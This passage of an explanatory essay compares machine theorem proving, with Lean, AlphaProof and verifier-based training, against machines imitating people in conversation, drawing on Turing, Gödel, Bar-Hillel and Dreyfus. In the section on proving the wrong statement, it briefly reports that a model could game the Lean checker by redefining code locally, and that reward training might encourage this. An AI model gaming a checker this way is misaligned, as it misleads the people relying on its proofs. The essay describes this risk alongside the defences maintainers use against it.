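# Is mathematical discovery easier for machines than imitating people?

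## What is being compared

Whether mathematical discovery is easier for machines than imitating people is a question about the order in which artificial intelligence acquires human abilities. A rule can usually settle whether a mathematical answer is right, but ordinary conversation has no such test. Alan Turing ended *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking which intellectual field machines should take up first. He wrote that many people would start with something very abstract, such as chess, and that one could also give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He did not know which approach was right and thought that people should try both.

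Maier reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, and released it in November 2026. Since 2025, language models, the programs behind chatbots, have also passed as human in controlled tests of a few minutes of typed chat.

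### The argument

A formal domain is a field, such as chess or axiomatic mathematics, where explicit rules fix the legal moves and the test of success. The argument that machines should master mathematics first rests on four premises:

1. Explicit rules fix what counts as a proof, so a machine can check one without human judgement.
2. Where a machine can check success it can also search: it can make many attempts, discard the failures and learn from the rest.
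3. A conversation can turn to any subject, and no rulebook settles which reply a person would give.
4. A task with rules and a check is easier for a machine than a task with neither.

Therefore machines should master mathematics before they can pass as people.

Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops the proof-checking software Lean, makes the case for checking and search in the magazine Asterisk. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could improve by trial and error because the rules of Go settle who has won. Free-form text needs human judges, who are in limited supply. Marblestone places mathematics between the two because its literature ranges far more widely than any board game, but a computer can still verify a proof.

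Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every case. His example was a driver who stops at red traffic lights and goes at green ones, and then meets a faulty light showing both. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause some further difficulty. Kucharski's *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence* describes the Prussian legal code of 1794, whose drafters wanted to cover every possible situation. It ran to more than 17,000 articles, and judges still met cases it didn't cover.

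The premise that rules make a task easier is the one most open to attack, using a distinction Turing drew. He separated rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which govern what people do whether or not anyone can state them. The lack of a complete set of rules of conduct is not evidence that there are no such laws. A programmer who has to type in the rules can't proceed without them, but a machine that learns from examples may be able to, provided the regularities exist and it has enough examples of them. The main dispute is how far the argument applies to machines that learn.

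### What a proof checker does

The modern idea of a formal proof comes from Hilbert's *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1927). Hilbert wanted to turn every mathematical proposition into a formula and every inference into a manipulation of signs. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a proof in modern wording as a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ ("if Aⱼ then Aᵢ"). A statement is provable if some proof ends with it.

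If the axioms include P, P ⇒ Q and Q ⇒ R, then the list P, P ⇒ Q, Q, Q ⇒ R, R is a proof of R. To check the third entry, Q, one looks back for P and P ⇒ Q and compares the symbols. A machine can do this because it doesn't require knowing what P, Q and R mean.

Mathematicians almost never write formal proofs. They persuade one another in ordinary language, and referees sometimes miss errors. Harrison, in *Formal Proof* (2008), recalls that Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for a decade before anyone found the flaw. Full formal proofs were too long and tedious for people to write until computers made them practical, though for a long time they still took great effort. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000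 lines.

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and its users have since built a shared library, Mathlib, which by Hales's figures holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Anyone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from the library and go on. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate school. Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from Abramov's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025):

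```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names and states the theorem. The second line is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that anything equals itself. If the statement were 2 = 3 with the same proof, Lean would report an error. Replacing `rfl` with `sorry`, a placeholder for unfinished work, removes the goal without proving anything, so a careful reader checks that no `sorry` remains.

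Suppose a stranger at a bus stop grumbles that the bus is late again, and the woman beside him answers, "Tell me about it." Her words literally ask for information, but nearly every English speaker would hear agreement. A dozen other replies would have worked as well, and the same reply would be strange from a tourist who had never taken that bus before. Software can check her spelling and grammar, but there is no list of acceptable replies to compare hers with, so the only way to test whether it fits is to ask people, who may disagree.

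Lean's verdict also has limits. It does not cover whether 2 = 2 was worth proving, or whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Somebody might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. Accidentally making a statement too weak would do more harm, because there might then be a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People have to read the statement, which can take a lot of work. At the time of the post, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked.

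The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers four separate requirements. The statement must be the right one, the code must compile, the theorem in the code must be exactly that statement, and independent checking programs must accept the finished proof. Human judgement was needed mainly for the statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted as part of Mathlib.

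### The imitation game

Turing proposed his game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong guess, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

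A common modern version, the three-party Turing test, leaves out the man and woman. A judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and must say which is the person. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine, so guessing would give 50%. Turing set a lower bar, expecting that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 30%.

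In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the player answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A player trying to pass as human benefits from being slow and making occasional mistakes. Turing also noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic was slow and inaccurate.

### How a language model learns

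Developers train a large language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, it outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Training lowers the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A word with p = 1 adds nothing, a word with p = 1/2 adds one bit, and a word with p = 1/1000 adds about ten. After training on an enormous amount of text, the model can continue a passage much as people would, whether the passage is a proof or a quarrel about football.

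The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For conversation, the scores come from people or from a second model trained to copy people's judgements. Marblestone warns in Asterisk that such a model is an imperfect guide to what is correct. For a formal proof, the scores can come from a verifier, a procedure that reliably checks whether an answer is right with little computation. Lean can score as many attempts as the developers have the computing power to run.

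Turing tried a simple form of training by reward and noticed its weakness. If a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess. Training by prediction avoids this problem because every word of a text provides a correction, while a scored proof of a thousand lines may provide only a pass or a fail.

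The two stages therefore favour different sides of the comparison. Reward works best where a verifier exists, which helps mathematics, as expected from the old argument. Pretraining, though, trains the model to imitate people using a large part of what they have written, so nobody had to write down the rules of conversation.

### Four targets

"Mathematics" and "imitating people" can each mean a narrow task or a wide one. The narrow mathematical task is to find a proof of, or a counterexample to, a statement that somebody has already written down. Proof search means looking for a chain of valid steps that leads from the axioms to the statement. A verifier can check whether the search has succeeded.

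Mathematical discovery is much broader, and includes choosing questions and inventing concepts. Marblestone calls the ability to come up with theorems worth proving the ultimate goal, and thinks it may need something like taste. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, holds that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematics and that its product is human understanding. On that view, a machine could prove every theorem on a list without doing the real work. The argument faces a difficulty even if one rejects that view, because Lean can check an answer but no comparable program can check whether a question is good.

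For imitating people, the narrow task is to pass as human in a short chat with a stranger. The machine has to produce only a few minutes of plausible text and doesn't have to imitate a specific person. The wide task is to reproduce how a person or a whole population behaves over a long time. An old friend would notice if the machine forgot a quarrel or suddenly changed its opinion, which a stranger could not. For a population, the machine has to get the spread of answers right as well as the typical answer.

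Turing's example of the differential analyser, an early calculating machine that was not digital, shows how much these social tasks differ. The analyser gives slightly inexact answers, and a digital computer could not predict exactly what it would print for π. But the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. An answer of the right sort is enough for a short chat and, if the probabilities are accurate, roughly enough for imitating a population. Imitating one particular person requires more, because that person's next answer is a fact that the imitator can get wrong. Observing the person may not make that answer predictable. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from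 its replies to predict the next.

Of these four targets, the old argument compares a narrow one, proving stated theorems, with a wide one, imitating a person over the long run. Its premise about checking fits the first, and its premise about open-ended conversation fits the second much better than it fits five minutes with a stranger. The argument gives a fair reason to expect machines to prove stated theorems before they can stand in for a person over years, but hardly any reason to expect them to make mathematical discoveries before they can pass for a person in a short chat.

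### Meanings of "easier"

Sometimes "easier" means that machines succeeded earlier. Dates are simple to compare, but they depend on where people put their effort. According to Asterisk, the start-up Harmonic raised $75 million on the prospect that mathematics would be a good testbed for reasoning in general. If investors choose a field because its answers can be checked, machines may succeed there sooner than the difficulty of the work alone would suggest.

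"Easier" can also mean that the task needs less computing or less human help. For a proof, a fair count of the help includes the people who chose the problem, wrote the formal statement or stepped in when the machine got stuck. For a chat, it includes whoever wrote the persona prompt, the instructions that tell a model what sort of person to pretend to be. Even then, the totals are hard to compare, because a machine can fail a thousand times before it finds a proof and use up only computing time, but it gets one attempt with each judge in a Turing test.

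"Easier" can also mean that machines end up further above human level. A machine can prove theorems that no person has proved, with no obvious limit. Imitation has a limit because the standard is a human being. A win rate above 50% means that judges find the machine more convincing than the real person beside it, which reflects the judges' expectations as much as the machine's performance. Turing's example of a wrong sum suggests that superhuman arithmetic would only give the machine away.

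Finally, success may be easier to confirm in mathematics than in imitation. Once experts agree on the statement, software can determine whether a formal proof is valid, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. A Turing test only estimates how often a machine passes as human. With 100 games and a true win rate of 50%, chance alone will often move the measured rate by up to ten percentage points either way, and with 1,000 games the margin is still about three. The result also depends on the judges, the time limit and the prompt, so a longer conversation or a more suspicious judge may change it.

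## Why proofs might be easy for machines: searching and checking

Checking a finished proof takes little computation, but finding one can take more than any computer could perform. The argument that machines should master mathematics first depends on whether quick checks can make the search feasible.

### The cost of checking

*Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2025) quotes a 1933 lecture in which the logician Kurt Gödel remarked that a machine could apply the rules of inference. How long a machine takes to check a proof this way depends on the proof's length. For each line of a 1,000-line formal proof, a crude checker could try every pair of earlier lines until it found two that fit. The last line has about a million pairs to try and the whole proof has about 333 million, which a laptop can get through in seconds. If each line lists the two lines it comes from, the checker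 needs only one comparison per line, so doubling the length of the proof doubles the work.

Definitions add little to the checking time. As *Compression is all you need* (2026) explains, applying a definition only requires checking that certain properties have already been derived, and the time needed grows at most in proportion to the length. A one-line proof can be an exception if it instructs Lean to do a long calculation, because the checker then has to do all of it.

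### The limits of searching

A simple method eventually finds a proof of any provable statement. It writes out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a proof. If the statement has no proof, the method runs forever, and nobody watching can tell whether a proof is still to come.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved that no method can avoid this problem, because no procedure can correctly decide for every statement of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", whether it has a proof. Turing showed how to write, for any computing machine, a formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a certain symbol. He had already shown that no procedure can predict for every machine whether it will print that symbol, so no procedure can decide provability either.

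A simultaneous search for a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation would always end if one of the two existed, but Gödel showed in 1931 that some statements of arithmetic have neither. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, includes the caveat that a conjecture might be independent of Lean's axioms, which would make the task unsolvable. A mathematician working from the same axioms could not prove the conjecture either.

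Limiting the length of proofs makes it decidable whether a statement has one, because there are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols to check. But the number of strings grows exponentially with n, and the problem is NP-complete when time is measured against n and the length of the statement. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked fast, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

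Planning a party shows why short proofs can be so hard to find. The host has 50 possible guests and a list of rules, such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob and Cat can't both come". There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible guest lists. Now let R(x) mean "x is red", and let φ be all the rules joined together, with "x₁ is red" in place of "Ann comes", "x₂ is red" in place of "Bob comes", and so on. Consider the statement

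(∃y R(y)) ∧ (∃z ¬R(z)) ⇒ ∃x₁ … ∃x₅₀ φ(R(x₁), …, R(x₅₀))

In words, if something is red and something isn't, then there are 50 things, repeats allowed, whose colours satisfy the rules. If an acceptable guest list exists, the statement has a short proof, in which we choose a red thing for each guest who comes and a non-red thing for each guest who stays at home, then check each rule. If no such list exists, the statement is false whenever some things are red and others aren't, so it has no proof. A fast way to tell whether short proofs exist would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

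### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel considered a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of n symbols (Gödel, 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, English translation). He asked how fast φ(n), the number of steps the best possible machine would need in the worst case, grows with n. He stated that φ(n) is at least k · n for some constant k, a bound that the logician Sam Buss proved publicly in 1992.

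If φ(n) grew only about as fast as k · n, or even k · n², machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". Mathematicians could choose an n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

Suppose a notation has 50 symbols and a proof is 1,000 symbols long. There are 50¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, strings of that length, but a machine that took n² steps would need only one million steps. Gödel thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows this slowly, because mathematicians had already found reductions of this size in the number of steps for other finite problems.

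Gödel's letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, writes that its question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem, where P is the class of problems that a fast procedure can solve. A machine as quick as the one Gödel hoped for would mean that P = NP, and most specialists have long believed that P ≠ NP. Today's provers succeed by guessing well, but they do not meet his standard, since a failed search is weak evidence that no proof exists.

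### Guidance and lemmas

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) roughly estimates search time as T ∼ bᴰ, where b is the number of choices at each step and D is the number of steps to the goal. If there are 30 legal moves at each step and the proof takes 20 steps, there are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible paths. A computer that tried a million paths per second would need about 10¹⁶ years, some 800,000 times the age of the universe. If a guide leaves only two plausible moves at each step, there are 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and the same computer finishes in about a second.

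The guide has to be very reliable. If it keeps the right move 95% of the time, the chance that it keeps all 20 steps of a proof is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99%, the chance is about 82%. Most theorems have more than one proof, which improves the odds, but the remaining proofs may be longer. Searching for a 40-step proof with two moves per step means checking about 1.1 trillion paths, which takes 13 days.

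Lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a theorem, reduce the search even without guidance. If the 20-step proof breaks into four lemmas of five steps each, a computer can search for each one separately. It then has 4 × 30⁵, or about 97 million, paths to try, which takes less than two minutes. A checker can confirm that a lemma holds, but it can't suggest which lemma to try.

Programmers used to write the rules that guide a proof search by hand. A language model can learn this guidance from examples, and a prover can then improve on those examples by attempting proofs and learning from a checker's verdicts.

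### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is a prover that Google DeepMind announced in July 2024. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning program that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the reason for working in Lean. Models that reason in ordinary language have far more text to learn from, but they can produce plausible steps that are wrong. Lean catches wrong steps, but people have written relatively little in it. AlphaProof's training loop makes up for this shortage:

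1. A version of Google's Gemini model translates mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. It translates only the statements, so no human proof is necessary.
2. AlphaProof's network looks at a proof state, meaning the goals still to prove and the facts available. It proposes tactics, which are Lean commands that each carry out a step, and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be.
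3. A search program builds a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. It spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising.
4. Lean runs each tactic and reports the new proof state or an error. A proof is complete when no goals remain.
5. Training strengthens the network's tendency to propose the tactics that appeared in successful proofs.
6. The improved network returns to the problems and solves some that were previously out of reach.

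Suppose a program is trying to prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n. One tactic splits the problem into two cases, n even and n odd. Another rewrites the expression as n(n + 1). Only one of these tactics has to work, but if the program uses the split, it must prove both resulting goals. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof marks such a point as an "AND node" and first works on the goal that looks hardest. If that goal turns out to be hopeless, the program has wasted no time on the easier one.

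Search partly answers Turing's objection that rewards and punishments carry little information. A finished 200-step proof gives the network 200 examples of a situation and a tactic that worked there, even though the only reward was a single pass for the whole proof.

DeepMind's announcement reports about one million source problems and several weeks of training. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the later paper in Nature, reports 80 million formal statements, which implies that Gemini wrote many versions of each problem. Some versions were surely wrong, but *The Age of Proofs is over*, a post on a mathematics forum, points out that learning to solve a slightly different problem is just as useful for training. AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, so it can learn from a translation that has accidentally become false.

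For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The combined score was 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the machines solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problems and trained on its proofs of them until it could solve the originals.

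Other systems soon did better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects 7,559 Lean statements from Google DeepMind and academic partners and tests several systems on 100 of them. Half of the 100 are research problems that people had already solved, and the rest are mostly small checks and textbook exercises. An updated AlphaProof proved 43.1% with 1,000 search simulations and 48.7% with 16,000, so sixteen times as much searching added less than six percentage points.

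General-purpose language models gained much more from access to Lean. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% in one attempt without tools, and 68% when it could run Lean, read the error messages and try again. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna went from 26.5% to 62%. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts, since no model in the test got extra attempts without Lean. But without Lean, the models could not have checked which attempts were correct, so extra attempts alone would probably have helped less.

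### Wei's rule

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed a general rule: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. In his account, training is easiest when a task has five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
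- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the score can rank solutions as better or worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

Formal proofs have the first four but not the fifth, because Lean rejects a proof that is nearly right just as it rejects one that is completely wrong. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples, and AlphaProof's training on millions of statements, from easy to hard, works similarly.

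Wei also observes that preparation can make a task easier to verify. An answer key, for example, makes it trivial to check the answer to a competition problem. Lean's library Mathlib is preparation on a much larger scale, so mathematics is easy for machines partly because of work that people have already done.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify. He also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few of them for comparison. The prediction about solvable tasks is also hard to refute, because if AI keeps failing at a task, one can always say that the task was not solvable or not easy enough to verify.

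The rule also applies only to training by reward. A task such as conversation, which models learn mainly through pretraining, can be easy to learn without a verifier if there are enough examples of people doing it.

Quick checking clearly helps a prover, but one that has learned well enough beforehand can do without it while finding a proof. A news item from Aarhus University about one of its mathematicians describes two main kinds of AI system for research mathematics. Formal systems write proofs in languages such as Lean. Informal systems write ordinary prose that human experts have to check, which is slow and expensive. Even so, informal systems are among the strongest, and some recent results on open problems did not begin with a formal proof.

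### Why worst-case hardness matters little

AI systems find proofs that people could not, even though finding a short proof is NP-complete. This is possible because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Gödel's φ(n) is a maximum over all formulas, including ones that encode party-planning puzzles with no helpful pattern. Mathematicians rarely want to prove a statement like that. They usually choose questions related to things they already understand, and those relations help in choosing which steps to try.

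*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* says that people surely find long proofs both because they only find the easy ones and because there are clever ways to prove the statements that arise in practice. If so, a machine's success on famous conjectures is partly a result of how people chose them, and it doesn't show that the same machine could settle a statement picked at random.

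*Compression is all you need* raises the related question of whether proofs of interesting theorems use only shallow lemmas or pass through highly abstract statements. One could study this in Mathlib. If shallow lemmas are enough, a good guide and a fast checker should find many of these proofs. If the proofs need concepts that nobody has yet defined, the necessary step will not be on the list of 30 legal moves.

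The hardness results give people no advantage over machines. A person looking for a proof faces the same enormous number of paths and tries them much more slowly. The results imply that, unless P = NP, no machine can always find a short proof quickly, but the old argument requires only that machines be better than people at finding proofs.

### Proving the wrong statement

A checker verifies a proof only against the formal statement it is given. *Formal Conjectures* reports corrections to 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics, and sorts the errors into three levels. In a translation error, the Lean version misstated a clear original. In an underspecified case, the original left out an assumption that human readers would supply. In a source error, the original was wrong. Translation errors made up at least 83% of the corrections.

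Underspecified statements can cause trouble even for specialists. Problem 978 in the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of questions asked whether a certain kind of expression is free of high powers for infinitely many n. People who tried to write it in Lean found that it needed several more conditions, including that a number k be greater than 3 and not a power of two. The problem's wording changed as a result.

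Human review reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Reviewers with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution to the collection, but a later audit of the 100 test statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove as written. Three were weaker than intended, so a system could earn credit for proving something easier. Three is a small number for a benchmark, but the same kind of error in a claimed solution to a famous problem would make the claim worthless.

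Provers can help find these mistakes. When the maintainers inspected the proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof and similar systems produced across the collection, they mostly found errors in the statements. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* also reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system in which a language model can call on AlphaProof, was good at catching flawed formal statements. A surprisingly quick solution to an old problem is therefore a reason to recheck the formal statement.

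The risk is smaller in some fields than in others. *OEIS Open* used conjectures about integer sequences partly because they generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. A statement like the Hodge conjecture can go wrong in far more ways, because an error in any of its definitions would change its meaning.

*Formal Conjectures* warns that a model could also get around the checker by changing the surrounding Lean code, for example by redefining something locally, so that Lean accepts a proof of a different statement. Reward-based training could encourage this, because a trick that Lean accepts earns the same reward as a real proof. The maintainers use separate programs to compare the finished theorem with the original statement, and people inspect any claimed solution to an open problem.

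### Where the questions come from

Gödel limited his prediction to yes-or-no questions and left the axioms to people. Somebody still has to decide which questions to ask. *Assistants of Abstraction*, an essay by a mathematician who moved into AI, claims that most of a mathematician's effort goes into stating theorems. Even a small change in how a theorem is stated can make it easier or harder to prove. For example, the formula 1 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 is considerably easier to prove in Lean when stated as 2(1 + … + n) = n(n + 1). Lean can check either version, but it doesn't indicate that one is better.

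Researchers have automated part of the choice of which conjectures to try to prove, as in *OEIS Open*. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, began with 2,649 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. They asked Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. An agent based on Gemini then wrote these in Lean, and all but eight went into *OEIS Open*. The checker had no part in the selection. People had posed the conjectures, and Gemini's judgement of what is interesting came from its training on human writing.

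AlphaProof is a partial counterexample, because during the Olympiad it made up its own variations of the problems to practice on. It could score a variation by whether practicing on it helped solve the original problem. That works only when there is already a problem to solve, and mathematicians may take decades to agree on whether a new problem was worth pursuing.

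## Why conversation might be hard: common-sense knowledge

Lean can check a proof without interpreting its symbols, but conversation relies on common-sense knowledge, the everyday knowledge about people, objects and situations that speakers leave unstated. For decades, the main reason to expect machines to struggle with conversation was that nobody knew how to give them this knowledge.

### The box in the pen

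The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952, but by 1960 he thought that fully automatic, high-quality translation was only a dream. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argues this with a four-sentence story: "Little John was looking for his toy box. Finally he found it ..."

"Pen" can mean a tool for writing or an enclosure for small children to play in. Every competent reader of English chooses the enclosure, and Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same. Readers know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, so they know which kind of pen could hold a toy box. The story doesn't mention sizes, and neither would a translation program's dictionary. A program has to work out what the English means before it can translate it,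 so a machine talking with John's mother would have the same problem.

In a 1949 memorandum that helped to start research on machine translation, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested looking at the N words on either side of an ambiguous word. He thought a large enough N would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, but not for a computer that has only the text. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever an inkstand is nearby gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

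Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why one couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People don't store all these facts but infer them when needed, and he knew of no serious scheme for making a machine do so in the same circumstances.

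Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and supposed that they were rare in some scientific texts. His argument therefore shows only that a program without this knowledge will sometimes make mistakes, which a human editor would have to correct. Occasional corrections may be acceptable in translation. When a machine is imitating a person, though, one such mistake could give it away, because people make plenty of mistakes but hardly ever take a sentence to mean that a toy box is inside a ballpoint pen.

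He also warned that the last part of the work could be the hardest. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴, or 81, renderings remain. The program seems to have done nearly everything, but settling the remaining choices may take many times the effort, and he thought that a few per cent would stay out of reach. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, counting himself among a growing minority who were quite certain that unaided machine translation "will never approach" the quality of a qualified human translator's.

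### Dreyfus on rules and contexts

Bar-Hillel thought the encyclopedia would be impossibly large. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that no collection of facts and rules would be enough, whatever its size. The argument of Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, goes roughly as follows:

1. What an object or remark means depends on the situation. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight.
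2. A programmed computer can recognise the situation only by a rule that refers to features of the scene.
3. Which features matter, and what they mean, depends on a wider situation. A white coat might suggest a surgeon in a hospital but a cook in a restaurant.
4. The computer needs another rule to recognise the wider situation, and so on without end.

The regress would stop if some signs always meant the same thing, as a red spot does to a stickleback at mating time, but Dreyfus saw no such signs in human life. A programmer could write out a hierarchy of situations by hand, but would have to spell out everything that people take for granted, because any fact can matter in some situation.

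Dreyfus thought human behaviour could be orderly without a rule for every situation. He took an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had pointed out that traffic regulations permit some actions and forbid others without prescribing every movement of every driver. Traffic is orderly nonetheless. Turing had also used traffic to show that rules of conduct cannot cover every situation, but he left open the possibility that unstated laws govern behaviour. Dreyfus agreed that physical laws govern the brain, but denied that these amount to rules about knives and dinners.

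In a table of intelligent activities, Dreyfus placed theorem proving in two formal areas, one where a mechanical procedure exists and one where people need intuition as well as calculation. He placed translation and guessing riddles in a nonformal area, which he called totally intractable for computers, and he listed "None" under the kinds of program available for it. This order of difficulty is much the same as in the old argument.

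The same table contains a clue to how machines would get round the problem. According to Dreyfus, people learn nonformal skills from clear examples, and then follow what they have learned without appealing to rules. He briefly considered a computer that started like a child and learned its way to intelligence. That was beyond the techniques of the time, and he doubted it would work because people organise their world around their bodies and needs, which a computer doesn't share.

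Language models learn from examples, so nobody had to write them an endless series of rules for applying other rules. Their success in short chats fits Dreyfus's attack on hand-written rules, but it counts against his claim that computers could do nothing in the nonformal area. He could still say that a machine without a body doesn't understand dinner. The imitation game doesn't test that, however, because the judge sees only the replies.

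### Chess and an open world

William Benzon compares language with chess in *AI, Chess, and Language 1* (2024), a post on his blog New Savanna. He describes chess as having 64 squares, two players, six or so types of piece and exact rules for how each type moves. A convention for ending drawn-out games makes the number of possible games finite, and all of them form a single tree. In his account, how well someone plays depends on how much of the interesting part of the tree they know, and computers beat the best players because they have explored parts that no human has.

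Many words get their meaning from the physical world. Benzon calls the part of the world that a domain depends on its "geometric footprint". The footprint of chess is a board and some pieces, which a program can replace with symbols without losing anything. The footprint of language is large, complex and poorly defined. New Savanna's *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes chess as bounded and well defined, and language as neither.

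Benzon also writes that nobody could enumerate all possible texts. Strictly speaking, a program could, just as it could list every string of symbols in search of a proof, but it couldn't sort the texts into good and bad replies. Mathematics is also unbounded, since proofs can be of any length and there is no finite tree of them, but a checker can sort valid proofs from invalid ones. The old argument therefore depends on language being ill defined, not just unbounded.

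In a 1975 paper that Benzon thinks researchers have neglected, Miriam Yevick compared two ways of identifying objects by sight. Step-by-step symbolic processing was more efficient for simple shapes, and neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal numbers, were more efficient for complex ones. Benzon suggests that the result extends to other tasks, which would explain why the symbolic methods that worked for chess did poorly with language. Yevick's result is about shapes, so it doesn't establish this.

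### Moravec's paradox

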